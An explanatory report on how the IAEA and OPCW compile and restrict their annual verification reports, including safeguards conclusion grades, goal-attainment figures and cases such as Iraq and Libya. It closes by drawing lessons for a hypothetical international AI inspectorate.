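# Annual Verification Reports of the IAEA and the OPCW, Their Restricted Circulation, and Lessons for an AI Inspectorate

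## What are the annual verification reports, and who are they written for?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague send inspectors to check that governments are keeping their promises about nuclear material and chemical weapons. Once a year each organisation writes a report on how the checking went and gives the full text to its member governments. The public receives the opening parts of the IAEA's report and a separate, shorter document from the OPCW.

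### What the two organisations verify

The IAEA's inspections are based mostly on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Every member state except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states agrees not to make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and to let the IAEA check the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. These checks, called safeguards, include accounting for the material, inspecting the places that hold it, and monitoring those places with seals and cameras between inspections. The IAEA also has narrower agreements for particular facilities or items in states outside the treaty, and voluntary agreements for selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states. It applied safeguards for 190 states in 2024, according to *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

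Much of this is bookkeeping. A plant operator records what nuclear material came in, what went out and what is left, and inspectors compare the records with their own measurements. If material is missing, the state may have diverted it to a weapon. The IAEA judges how much missing material matters using the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one nuclear weapon. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (2020), a history from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, lists this as 8 kg for plutonium, for example, and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Each kind of material also has a time limit, which reflects how long a state would need to turn it into something usable in a weapon. The limit is one month for separated plutonium and a year for natural uranium. Inspectors aim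 to be able to detect the diversion of one significant quantity from a facility within that time.

The OPCW implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force on 29 April 1997. The Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and obliges states to destroy the ones they have. OPCW inspectors watch the destruction. They also visit ordinary chemical plants, because many chemicals with civilian uses could go into weapons too, and this second task takes up most of their visits. Of the 321 inspections in the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2017* (2018), 241 were at industrial sites. (That total leaves out the organisation's work in Syria, which it counts separately.)

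### Who supervises the inspectors

In both organisations, a permanent staff called the Secretariat carries out the inspections and writes the reports. A committee of member states, called the governing body here, supervises the Secretariat. At the IAEA this is the Board of Governors, which has 35 members and generally meets five times a year, according to the IAEA's annual report for 2022. At the OPCW it is the Executive Council, which has 41 members. The governing body reports to a yearly conference of all member states.

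The members of these committees are governments, so the inspectors are supervised by representatives of states they inspect. In June 2026 the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna delivered a statement to the Board on the IAEA's report for 2025, commending the Secretariat and expressing satisfaction with its favourable conclusion about Japan. The overlap can be more awkward. According to the OPCW's *Report of the 109th Session of the Executive Council* (2025), the Council dealt in July 2025 with formal requests for clarification from Mauritania, Chad and Benin to Sudan, under its agenda item on chemical weapons use. Sudan had a seat on the Council, while the three requesting states attended as observers. The Council noted the requests and Sudan's answers and kept the matter open.

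A governing body usually "notes" a report, which records that it has received and discussed the report without committing anyone to agree with the contents.

Member states without a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council can attend its sessions as observers. In the year to July 2020, an average of 49 observer states attended each session, and the Council granted every observer's request to speak, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Executive Council on the Performance of Its Activities* (2020).

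The annual report gives a government news of inspections in other states. It doesn't need the report for its own inspections, because under the standard NPT agreement the IAEA sends it a statement of results for each facility, usually within 60 days of the inspection, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary. In 1978, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear plants, described the annual report as their principal means of learning how safeguards were working abroad. If a US government agency relied on the report that much, smaller member states presumably relied on it even more.

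The public is the last audience for these reports. It can read only what the Board agrees to release from the IAEA's report, while the Director-General, who heads the Secretariat, issues the OPCW's public document directly.

### The two reports

The IAEA's annual report is the Safeguards Implementation Report (SIR), which informs the Board about the inspectors' operations and the problems they met. It began when the Board wanted standard requirements for safeguards work, and the first one covered 1976. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) quote its main conclusion that no significant quantity of safeguarded material had been diverted in any of the 41 states with inspections. Goldschmidt (2013), in *Serious Deficiencies Exposed by Latest IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report*, likened the SIR to an annual health checkup. The Secretariat now circulates it in spring, marked for official use only, and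 the Board considers it in June. The Board normally authorises publication of the opening parts, chiefly the Safeguards Statement, which gives the year's conclusions. Only member states receive the more detailed material.

The OPCW's counterpart is the Verification Implementation Report (VIR), a classified document on the year's declarations and inspections. The organisation has produced one from the start. The OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998) cites a VIR on the verification work of 1997, in a version dated June 1998. The OPCW also issues a public Verification Summary, which contains no classified information but is still partly for governments. When the Director-General issued the summary for 2017, the covering note described it as especially valuable to member states with no representation in The Hague, and mentioned the wider audience after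 them.

Both organisations also publish a general annual report, whose title is easily confused with that of the verification report. The IAEA's Annual Report goes from the Board to the conference of all members and has one chapter on nuclear verification. The OPCW's public report on how it implemented the Convention in 2024 is dated November 2025 (OPCW 2025). These general reports cover all of each organisation's work, while the SIR and the VIR give the detailed accounts of verification.

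### Compliance and performance

Mark Hibbs, an analyst of nuclear verification at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out in *Safeguards in the Spotlight* (2013) that the SIR contains two judgements. The first is about compliance, or whether states kept their obligations. The second is about performance, or how well states and inspectors carried out the verification itself. States have to file reports on time, give inspectors access and answer questions, while inspectors have to make the visits, take the measurements and follow up anything that looks odd. Hibbs added that the credibility of the compliance judgement depends on the performance of both. He was writing about the IAEA, but the distinction applies equally to the OPCW and to any other body that inspects and then reports.

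Hibbs was referring to a misreading of the leaked SIR for 2012, in which the Secretariat complained that 71 states had not responded in time to its requests for information or clarification. People on Twitter took this to mean that nearly half of all nations were "not complying". Hibbs found that nearly all the frequently late states were developing countries with very few declared nuclear activities, and concluded that they needed the IAEA's help to meet their obligations. He did not think late paperwork showed that any of them was cheating. He also admitted that his own remark to a Reuters reporter had added to the confusion.

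The two judgements overlap somewhat, though. Goldschmidt, writing the same month about the same leaked report, worried less about late forms than about states that had restricted inspectors' access or refused environmental sampling. He noted that inspectors had met such failures in every recent case of a state later found in violation: North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria. The IAEA's own glossary lists the inability to attain a safeguards objective in a state, "regardless of the reason", as a possible anomaly. On this view, a state's poor performance can be evidence about its compliance.

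The strength of that evidence depends on how often honest states also obstruct inspectors, which Goldschmidt's four cases can't show. Hibbs's files suggest that they do so fairly often. The files describe quite a number of states, mostly ones with significant nuclear programmes, that had resisted IAEA requests for more information and access at critical times, and Hibbs did not infer that they were cheating. Still, refusing inspectors entry deserves more suspicion than filing a form late, and readers can only tell which happened if the report describes what the state did.

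### Activity figures and performance figures

Most of the numbers in verification reports are activity figures, which count what inspectors did. For 2017, the OPCW reported 321 inspections and 7,544 inspector days (one inspector day is one inspector in the field for one day). A performance figure measures how far the inspectors met their goals, or how likely they were to detect a violation. The OPCW also included a performance figure in its summary for 2017, reporting that the Secretariat met its mandated inspection aims at all of the inspections, though 24 turned up issues that needed further attention.

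Activity figures don't reliably show how good the inspectors are. In 1997, its first year, the OPCW completed 125 inspections and recorded 7,565 inspector days. Twenty years later it was doing more than two and a half times as many inspections in almost the same number of days. We can't tell from these totals whether the inspectors had become more efficient or less thorough. The change is partly due to a different mix of work, since about 61% of the days in 1997 went into continuously monitoring destruction plants in the United States.

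Performance figures are closer to what a reader wants to know, but they also need careful reading. The OPCW's perfect score is the Secretariat's assessment of its own inspections, and it covers only the sites inspectors visited. In the largest class of chemical plant, they visited 169 of 4,234 sites. The IAEA's main performance figure has been goal attainment, the share of inspected facilities at which it met its own inspection goals. This measure is more demanding because the goal is to detect a specific amount of missing material within a specific time, but it still depends on whether the goal is the right one.

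### Why "no violation found" has two explanations

In most years, the main conclusion of a verification report is that inspectors found nothing wrong. The states may have complied, or the inspectors may have been unable to detect that they hadn't. If inspectors caught a certain kind of violation one time in ten, nine out of ten violators would get the same result in the report as a state that complied.

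The IAEA's present wording at least shows the reasoning behind its findings. The Secretariat can draw the "broader conclusion" for states that have given it wider access under an additional protocol, a supplement to the safeguards agreement. It reports that it found no indication of diversion or of undeclared nuclear material and activities, and concludes "on this basis" that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. How reliable that conclusion is depends on how thoroughly the inspectors looked.

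Iraq is the standard example of a clean result that misled people. In the Safeguards Statement for 1990, the Secretariat reported no event that would indicate the diversion of a significant amount of safeguarded material, and considered it reasonable to conclude that the material under safeguards had remained in peaceful use or was otherwise adequately accounted for. In 1991, after the Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq, an NPT member with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, had been running a secret nuclear weapon programme. With new access rights from the UN Security Council, the IAEA found undeclared material, uranium enrichment work and development of a weapon design. According to the NTI history, the IAEA at that time had no procedures for detecting a programme without obvious links to declared facilities, so inspectors could have met all their goals in Iraq and still missed the secret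 programme.

Specialists had seen the general problem much earlier. *IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report (SIR) Covering 1977* (Smith and Shea, 1978), sent by two Nuclear Regulatory Commission officials to their commissioners, contains a staff review of the first part of the second SIR. The IAEA had concluded that no diversion occurred in any of the 40 states with regular inspections. For 34 of them, it considered its verification adequate to confirm by measurement that the material was there. For the other six, the conclusion rested at least partly on qualitative considerations. The reviewers could not check these conclusions because the IAEA had not given its criteria for adequate verification or explained what it meant by material "confirmed to the satisfaction of the Secretariat".

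### What an AI inspectorate would be

An AI inspectorate would be an international body that verifies compliance with an agreement on artificial intelligence, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a single model. No such body exists, so any statement about how it should report is a proposal or an inference from what other inspectorates have done.

The IAEA and the OPCW are the obvious precedents for an AI inspectorate because its situation would be so similar to theirs. They oversee technologies with large legitimate uses, often held by private companies with secrets to protect, and they answer to the governments they inspect. The IAEA's SIR goes back to 1976 and the OPCW's VIR to 1997, which is long enough to include failures as well as routine years.

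The nuclear precedent fits AI less well on measurement. An inspector can weigh plutonium, and once the IAEA had settled on 8 kg as the amount that matters, it could ask at each facility whether its inspectors would have noticed that much going missing. AI has no agreed equivalent of this threshold. Until the parties to an agreement decide what size of violation inspectors must be able to detect, and how fast, an AI inspectorate could report how many data centres it had visited but would have no goal to measure those visits against.

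## What is in the IAEA's Safeguards Implementation Report, and how much is published?

The SIR has seven lettered parts and two appendices, of which the IAEA publishes only the first two parts. In the report for 2019, whose full text leaked, these fill 21 of more than 90 pages. They contain the year's conclusions, the names of the states under each conclusion, and a summary of much of the rest. Only member governments receive the detail: how the checks went in each group of states, how often inspectors had problems, what safeguards cost for each state, and a set of figures for every state.

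### The yearly cycle

The Secretariat begins work on the report by evaluating each state internally, and it draws the conclusions from these evaluations. Their review lasts until about the end of March. For *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (IAEA, 2020), the Secretariat completed evaluations of 183 states between April 2019 and March 2020, and the Director General's report to the Board is dated 29 April.

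At the end of the opening summary, under the heading "Recommended Action", the Director General invites the Board to take note of the report and to authorise the release of the Safeguards Statement and the longer Background to the Safeguards Statement and Summary. The Director General made the same two requests a year earlier, in the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019). The release is therefore routine, but the Board still has to agree to it each year, and the Director General's proposal covers only those two texts.

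The report for 2025, numbered GOV/2026/24, went through the same process at the Board's meeting of 8 to 12 June 2026. The EU supported the recommended action in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026). In *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026), the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, asked for the Statement and the Background to be made public. The Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna supported "the authorization of its partial release as proposed". None of the three asked for more to be published.

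The IAEA published the Statement for 2025 the same month. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority reported the publication on 24 June and summarised the results in a Japanese-language notice, *国際原子力機関（ＩＡＥＡ）による「２０２５年版保障措置声明」の公表* (2026). So the public waits until about six months after the year ends, roughly six weeks longer than member states.

Governments' public speeches to the Board also reveal a little about the full report. Australia's delegate mentioned a section on naval nuclear propulsion (reactors that power submarines and other ships) and thanked the Secretariat for information on its use of AI. The contents list of the leaked 2019 edition has no heading for either subject, so the report has changed somewhat since then. The part-by-part account below follows that edition.

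### What each part contains

| Part of the 2019 report | Pages | Contents | What the Director General proposed to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Safeguards Statement | 1–2 | The year's findings and conclusions for each type of safeguards agreement | All of it |
| B. Background and Summary | 3–21 | How the Secretariat reaches its conclusions, which states fall under each, short accounts of disputed cases, total spending, lists of agreements in force | All of it |
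| C. Safeguards implementation | 22–29 | Results for each group of states, with explanatory notes on some individual states | Nothing beyond the conclusions in A and B |
| D. Areas of difficulty | 29–34 | Late or missing reports, restricted access, visa problems, security concerns | About a page of summary in B |
| E. Effectiveness and efficiency | 34–52 | Planning, equipment, sample analysis, information systems, quality management | A short summary in B |
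| F. Expenditures and resources | 53–62 | Budget, staff, training, estimated safeguards costs by state | Spending totals in B |
| G. Further activities | 62–63 | A voluntary reporting scheme and the monitoring of neptunium and americium | Nothing |
| Appendix I | 65–69 | Data on safeguards activities, added up for all states | Some totals in B |
| Appendix II | from 70 | The same kinds of data by group and by state | Nothing |

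Part A is short and contains almost no names. It has one numbered paragraph for each type of agreement, giving the number of states and the Secretariat's findings and conclusions. Part B identifies the states.

Part B can be quite blunt about states already in open dispute with the IAEA. The published text of the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) reports that Iran had withdrawn its acceptance of several experienced inspectors. The Secretariat wrote that this had "directly and seriously affected" its ability to verify effectively in Iran, particularly at enrichment plants. The Background also has a passage on Syria, and the 2019 edition has about a page on North Korea, including what satellite images showed at its nuclear sites.

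The public text is much vaguer about ordinary difficulties. Part B of the 2019 report lists the areas in which the national authorities responsible for safeguards fell short, including giving inspectors access, but does not state how many states restricted access. The Secretariat adds that, despite these issues, it found no indication that gave rise to proliferation concern.

Part D has the missing numbers. Three states had kept inspectors out of certain areas inside declared facilities. The national authorities had indicated that these areas held no nuclear material, but without access inspectors could not verify that the facilities were free of undeclared material. The Secretariat resolved one of these cases during 2019 and reported significant progress on the others. Five more states failed to provide timely access, or the equipment or services that inspectors needed, so inspectors had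 to do extra work to meet their technical objectives.

These details matter because "no indication" of a problem means less if inspectors could not enter the place where they might have found one. The public received the assurance in part B without the three cases that would have let it ask about access. Member states received more information, but the passage gives only the number of states that restricted access and does not name them.

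Part D also gives more detail about missing and late paperwork. In 2019, 23 states submitted none of the declarations that the additional protocol requires, and another 18 submitted them with significant delays. Twenty-one of the 23 had a small quantities protocol, which relaxes the reporting rules for states with little or no nuclear material. These figures fit what Hibbs found about late paperwork in the 2012 report.

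According to the published part B, the IAEA spent €142.9 million from its regular budget on nuclear verification in 2019, and another €20.2 million from extra contributions. Part F has a section estimating the cost of safeguards by state, which the Board does not release.

### State-by-state figures

Appendix II is the most detailed part of the SIR. For each state it covers the amount of nuclear material under safeguards, the number of facilities, the inspectors' activities, the effort they spent and whether the state sent its reports on time. With these tables, a government can compare how closely the IAEA inspects two countries with similar nuclear industries. (The unit of effort is the calendar-day in the field, which includes travel and rest, so a remote country may look more heavily inspected than it is.)

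The IAEA publishes some state-level information elsewhere. The annex to its annual report for 2019 includes online tables of the number and types of facilities under safeguards in each state, and a list of those facilities.

States can also publish their own figures, and Japan publishes many. Its data for 2025 are in another Japanese-language document, the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *我が国における令和７年（２０２５年）の保障措置活動の実施結果及び国際原子力機関（ＩＡＥＡ）による「２０２５年版保障措置声明」の公表* (2026). In 2025, Japanese users of nuclear material filed 4,958 accounting reports with the regulator, and national inspectors spent 1,954 person-days on safeguards inspections. That total covers only Japan's own system, which works alongside the IAEA's, so it doesn't show how much time IAEA inspectors spent there. At the end of the year, Japan held about 213 tonnes of plutonium, some four-fifths of it at commercial power reactors.

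Japan's example suggests that some figures of this kind can be published despite confidentiality, at least where the state is willing. The legal grounds for restricting the IAEA's document are a separate matter. The public mainly lacks the same information for all states, collected by the IAEA on a common basis. Voluntary disclosure can't replace that, because the states with the most to hide are presumably the least likely to volunteer.

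Worldwide totals are much easier to find. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), a video at the IAEA's symposium in November 2026 gave several for 2025:

- nearly 3,000 verifications in the field
- nearly 1,000 samples collected
- nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras in service
- more than 2,800 commercial satellite images acquired
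- more than 24,000 seals verified

The video gave the number of states as 191, one more than in the Statement for 2025. These figures all measure activity, and none shows how the work was divided among states.

### The grades of conclusion

The Secretariat can draw several conclusions about a state, some stronger than others. Which one a state can get depends first on the agreements it has accepted.

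The strongest safeguards conclusion is the "broader conclusion", which covers all nuclear material in a state. Only a state with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol can receive it. The Secretariat checks whether everything it knows about the state is consistent. This includes the state's own reports, the results of the IAEA's verification work, and other information such as open sources or material from third parties. It must also address every anomaly, discrepancy and inconsistency it finds. If it completes this evaluation and finds nothing it considers a safeguards concern, it can draw the broader conclusion.

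In the Statement for 2023, the Secretariat also reported no indication of undeclared production or processing of nuclear material at declared facilities, a finding that was not in the 2019 wording. This covers the possibility that a state could make undeclared material at a known plant, without diverting declared material or using a secret site.

Once the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion for a state and the necessary arrangements are in place, it moves the state to "integrated safeguards". It can then inspect declared facilities less intensively because it has more confidence that nothing is hidden elsewhere. The IAEA applied integrated safeguards in 70 states for all or part of 2023. A mistaken broader conclusion could therefore make later mistakes more likely, because inspectors would visit less often.

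The next grade is a conclusion that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. States with an additional protocol receive this grade while the Secretariat is still evaluating whether they have undeclared material or activities. States without one cannot receive a higher grade. The Secretariat states in the Background that, without the protocol's measures, it cannot give credible assurance that such a state has no undeclared material or activities.

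Syria's case shows how narrow this conclusion is. In part B of the 2019 report, the Secretariat repeats its assessment that a building destroyed at Dair Alzour was very likely a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. Two paragraphs later, it concludes that Syria's declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The two judgements are compatible because the second covers only what Syria had declared. But a reader who saw only the second could easily think the IAEA had found no problems in Syria.

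Eight states have narrower agreements, which limit the conclusion further. For India, Israel and Pakistan, it covers only the items under safeguards. For the five nuclear-weapon states, the Secretariat concludes that material in the selected facilities stayed in peaceful activities or that the state withdrew it from safeguards as the agreement allows. Part B of the 2019 report adds that there were no such withdrawals in France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. China is the only one of the five not listed, so a reader would probably infer that it had withdrawn some material, as it was entitled to do.

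Finally, the Secretariat draws no conclusion for some states. North Korea has been one for years, because the IAEA can't carry out safeguards there. Three parties to the NPT had still not brought the required safeguards agreement into force at the end of 2025. The totals in the table below are the number of states where the IAEA applies safeguards, so they exclude North Korea and these three parties. The 2024 figures come from the IAEA's summary of that year's Statement, and the 2025 figures come from the Japanese regulator's summary.

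| Conclusion | 2019 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nuclear material in peaceful activities (broader conclusion) | 69 | 74 | 75 | 75 |
| Declared material in peaceful activities; state has an additional protocol | 62 | 62 | 61 | 63 |
| Declared material in peaceful activities; state has no additional protocol | 44 | 45 | 31 | 32 |
| Conclusion for some facilities only (Iran) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
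| No conclusion, because of an outdated small quantities protocol | 0 | 0 | 15 | 11 |
| Conclusion limited to specified items (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Conclusion limited to selected facilities (nuclear-weapon states) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **States where the IAEA applied safeguards** | **183** | **189** | **190** | **190** |

In 2025, the IAEA gave its strongest assurance for 75 of 190 states, or about two in five. The only state with a split result was Iran, where the Secretariat could not draw a conclusion about material at some of the facilities hit by military attacks in June 2025.

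The largest change in the table came from the IAEA's own practice. The original small quantities protocol, from 1974, suspended both a state's duty to give the IAEA an initial report on all its nuclear material and the IAEA's right to verify there. In 2005 the Board decided that this was a weakness in the safeguards system and approved a stricter text, but states had to agree to the change one by one. At the end of 2019, 32 states, including Saudi Arabia, still had the old version in operation. The Secretariat nevertheless continued to conclude that declared nuclear material in these states remained in peaceful activities.

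That was a weak basis for a conclusion, since such a state had no duty to declare its material and the inspectors had no right to check. The Secretariat announced in a footnote to the Statement for 2023 that it would stop drawing such conclusions. The following year it drew none for the 15 states that still had the old protocol. The number of favourable conclusions fell, but the Statement became more informative, because states that inspectors couldn't check no longer received the same conclusion as states that they could. The change may also have put some pressure on the states concerned. During 2024, Fiji, Mongolia, Oman and Sierra Leone accepted the stricter text, while Bolivia and Saudi Arabia gave up their small quantities protocols. We can't tell from the timing alone how far the IAEA's announcement caused this.

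The row for states with an additional protocol but no broader conclusion is harder to interpret, because the Secretariat's published explanation is the same for all of them: it has not yet completed its evaluation. An evaluation can remain incomplete for decades. Morocco first received the broader conclusion for 2024, 13 years after its additional protocol entered into force. Azerbaijan's protocol dates from November 2000, and the Secretariat still listed its evaluation as incomplete in the Statement for 2023. In restricted part C of the 2019 report, the Secretariat notes that the process may involve legal and administrative steps by both the state and the IAEA, so a long wait need not mean that inspectors suspect anything. But the same explanation also covers states where something specific has gone wrong.

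### How Libya lost the broader conclusion

Libya is a good test of what the public can work out. The opening summary of the 2019 report, which goes only to member states, includes the news that the Secretariat could no longer draw the broader conclusion for "one State". It does not name the state. (On the copy that the blog Arms Control Law posted in May 2020, as Arms Control Law's *2019 IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report* (2020), someone had typed "LIBYA" in a box on the same page.)

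The public never officially received that summary, but could have detected the change from part B, which gives the previous year's figures in brackets. The number of states with the broader conclusion fell from 70 to 69, while the number with an additional protocol but no broader conclusion rose from 59 to 62. The tables of agreements show that only two additional protocols entered into force in 2019, those of Benin and Ethiopia, and both countries joined the second group. The third addition must therefore be a state that lost the broader conclusion.

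The Background lists the states in each group, so a reader who also had the previous year's Statement could identify the state by looking for one that was no longer in the upper group. Libya is in the lower group for 2019, and restricted part C confirms that it was the state.

A footnote there gives the reason. Libya had declared nuclear material at a location in the country under its additional protocol, but the IAEA still could not verify what Libya reported about the material's actual status. The Secretariat wrote that this had eroded its ability to apply effective safeguards to that material and had affected its ability to draw the broader conclusion. It did not suggest that anyone had diverted the material, and it was working with Libya to resolve the issue.

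In part B, however, Libya and Benin appear in the same alphabetical list, under the general explanation that the evaluation process was not complete. Benin had just joined the system, with an additional protocol less than four months old at the end of 2019. In Libya, inspectors had lost the ability to check material they already knew about. In the leaked copy, a "41" next to Libya's name refers to the explanatory footnote, but the footnote is 19 pages later, in the restricted part.

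The footnote also shows that the Secretariat concluded that Libya's declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities even though it could not verify some of that material. The IAEA's rules allow this because the conclusion rests on finding no indication of diversion, and inspectors do not have to confirm the state of every item. The Secretariat may also have taken into account that Libya had declared the unverified material under the additional protocol, but the footnote does not explain how it weighed this.

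Libya was still in the lower group in the Statement for 2023, and by then Ukraine was in it too. The published list again gave only the general explanation for both. The public could eventually find a more specific reason for Ukraine in a June 2026 speech, in which the European Union told the Board that conditions outside Ukraine's control prevented the IAEA from verifying certain material that Ukraine had previously declared. Governments at the meeting, alone or as a group, can disclose such details when it suits them, but the public can't count on them to do so.

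Comparing lists from year to year reveals a problem only when it changes a state's grade. Part C of the 2019 report has another footnote, about Ukraine, which then still had the broader conclusion. Inspectors had not been able to carry out one planned verification at a place with declared nuclear material. The Secretariat looked at all its other information on Ukraine, found nothing that raised a proliferation concern, and drew the broader conclusion anyway. That judgement may well have been reasonable, but nobody outside the member governments could have questioned it from the published text, which has Ukraine in the upper list for 2019, between Turkey and Tanzania, with no footnote.

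## Do the IAEA's reports show how well its inspectors perform?

By 2015, the IAEA's reports no longer showed how well its inspectors performed, even to the governments that received the full Safeguards Implementation Report. Earlier editions had included goal attainment, the share of facilities at which inspectors met the IAEA's own inspection goals. The Secretariat first simplified this score and then left it out of the restricted text. Member states could still read how many inspections had taken place and what safeguards had cost, but not how often inspectors had met their goals.

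The evidence comes from Olli Heinonen, a former Deputy Director General who once headed the IAEA's safeguards department. *A return to transparent safeguards reporting* (Heinonen, 2017) compares the SIRs for 2000, 2010 and 2015. In his view, the SIR had changed from a report about performance into one about output, with more and more financial detail. The paper's annex has tables taken from the three reports, which made public some results that had gone only to governments. Heinonen presented the paper at a conference of nuclear material specialists while he was an adviser at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank in Washington.

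### What inspectors had to achieve

The goals depend on the significant quantity, roughly enough nuclear material for one weapon. About 200,000 significant quantities were under safeguards worldwide in 2015, according to *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2015* (IAEA, 2016).

Inspectors had two goals at each facility. The quantity goal covered the checks they needed to make before concluding that nobody had diverted a significant quantity during an accounting period, usually a year. The timeliness goal covered checks during the year to guard against a sudden diversion. Without those checks, if someone diverted plutonium in February, just after the annual stocktake in January, inspectors might not find out until the following year.

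The IAEA graded each goal as fully, partially or not attained, using its Safeguards Criteria, a uniform set of rules about which checks to make at each type of facility.

| Grade | Quantity goal | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Inspectors satisfied all the relevant criteria for every category of material at the facility | Inspectors satisfied the criteria for timely detection for every category, and kept within the time limits for repeating the physical stocktake and resolving anomalies |
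| Partial | Inspectors satisfied the criteria covering the most likely ways to divert the material | Inspectors did the required work in more than 70% of the intervals and overran neither time limit by more than 30% |
| Not attained | Inspectors left any activity in that smaller set of criteria incomplete | Inspectors did the required work in less than 70% of the intervals, or overran either time limit by more than 30% |

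The 70% rule counts only intervals in which the facility held at least one significant quantity. For a plant that stores separated plutonium all year, the one-month limit gives twelve intervals. Inspectors partially attain the timeliness goal if they do the required work in nine of them and keep to the other limits, but they fail if they do it in only eight.

These grades record whether inspectors completed the required work. They don't directly measure the chance of catching a violator. However, Heinonen wrote that fully attaining the quantity goal, together with the other required checks, gave high confidence that nobody had diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material. The IAEA gave the quantity goal more weight than the timeliness goal when drawing its conclusions.

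A missed goal wasn't evidence of diversion either. The Secretariat would confirm the result, look for the cause and ask the state to correct it. Where appropriate, it would also judge how much the failure mattered for its conclusion about the state.

### The scores for 2000

The SIR for 2000 gave separate results for "direct-use" material, which a state could put into a nuclear explosive without further enrichment or transmutation (turning one element into another in a reactor). Inspectors fully met the quantity goal at 88% of the 276 facilities with such material, partially met it at 7%, and missed it at the other 5%, or about 14 facilities. They fully met the timeliness goal at 85%, partially met it at 7%, and missed it at the other 8%, or about 22 facilities.

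Fifty-eight of the facilities had unirradiated direct-use material, the most sensitive kind because a state doesn't first have to separate it from highly radioactive spent fuel. Inspectors fully met the quantity goal at 93% of these facilities and partially at 2%, so they missed it at about three. In the report, the Secretariat analysed every failure without naming the facility or the country, so governments could ask what had gone wrong without the IAEA having to identify the sites.

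Heinonen also reproduced the results by type of facility, but the two rows for power reactors contain errors. The entries add up to 184 reactors for the quantity goal and 172 for the timeliness goal, although both rows give the total as 182. One wrong digit in each row would explain this. Changing the number of reactors where inspectors fully met the quantity goal from 158 to 156 makes that row add up and matches the printed 86%. Changing the number where they missed the timeliness goal from 4 to 14 makes the other row add up and matches the printed 8%. The table below uses the corrected figures, which change the overall result by less than one percentage point.

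| Type of facility | 2000: quantity goal fully met | 2000: timeliness goal fully met | 2010: "objectives met" | 2015: number of inspections (no result given) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | 156 of 182 (86%) | 155 of 182 (85%) | 178 of 194 (92%) | 635 |
| Reprocessing plants | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 4 (75%) | 7 of 8 (88%) | 41 |
| Enrichment plants | 6 of 9 (67%) | 8 of 9 (89%) | 11 of 14 (79%) | 330 |
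| Conversion and fuel fabrication plants | 34 of 38 (89%) | 38 of 38 (100%) | 41 of 52 (79%) | 264 |
| Other facilities | 109 of 119 (92%) | 105 of 119 (88%) | 218 of 235 (93%) | 626 |
| **Total** | **308 of 352 (88%)** | **309 of 352 (88%)** | **455 of 503 (90%)** | **1,896** |

The figures for 2010 and 2015 are totals across Heinonen's four groups of states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. They leave out the nuclear-weapon states and India, Israel and Pakistan.

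### One column in 2010, none in 2015

The SIR for 2010 replaced the separate grades for quantity and timeliness with a single column for facilities "with objectives met". In the main group, the states with the broader conclusion and integrated safeguards, inspectors met their objectives at 151 of the 163 power reactors the IAEA evaluated. The report no longer included separate results for direct-use material or a detailed analysis of each failure.

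The merged column makes it hard to tell whether the inspectors were doing better. In 2000 they fully met the quantity goal at 86% of power reactors and partially met it at another 8%. In 2010 the figure for "objectives met" at power reactors was 92%, which is an improvement if it counts only full attainment but a slight decline from 94% if it also counts partial attainment.

The denominator had changed as well. In 2000, every facility in the tables had a result. In 2010, the same groups of states had 646 facilities under safeguards, and the IAEA evaluated 503 of them. It may have left out the other 143 because integrated safeguards allow inspectors to visit declared facilities less often. Even so, a score of 90% is a weaker claim when it covers only the evaluated facilities.

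A government can still find useful questions to ask by comparing the old and new figures. At conversion and fuel fabrication plants, inspectors fully met the quantity goal in 89% of cases in 2000 but met their objectives in only 79% in 2010, which is a drop however one reads the new column. The new objectives may have been stricter, or the inspectors may have had more trouble at these plants.

For the main group, the SIR for 2015 listed 39 conversion and fuel fabrication plants under safeguards, 139 inspections and 924 person-days of inspection, but no longer reported whether inspectors had met their objectives. The gap is more striking for enrichment plants in states without an additional protocol, which included Argentina, Brazil and Iran. Inspectors spent 433 person-days at these plants in 2010 and met their objectives at six of the eight that the IAEA evaluated. In 2015 they spent 1,707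 person-days there, about four times as many, but member states did not learn whether the extra effort had been enough.

The leaked SIR for 2015 supports Heinonen's account. The facilities in his tables add up to the totals in the IAEA's own summaries for the four groups (535, 35, 13 and 96). Those summaries cover the amount of material, the inspectors' activities, their days in the field and the estimated cost, but not the share of objectives met. Heinonen's comparison ends with the 2015 report, but the omission seems to have continued. The IAEA listed much the same categories for its state-by-state tables in the SIR for 2019, and again none was for goal attainment.

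### Problems without results

Heinonen complained about the missing score and also argued that it had become increasingly hard to judge how the problems described in the SIR affected its conclusions.

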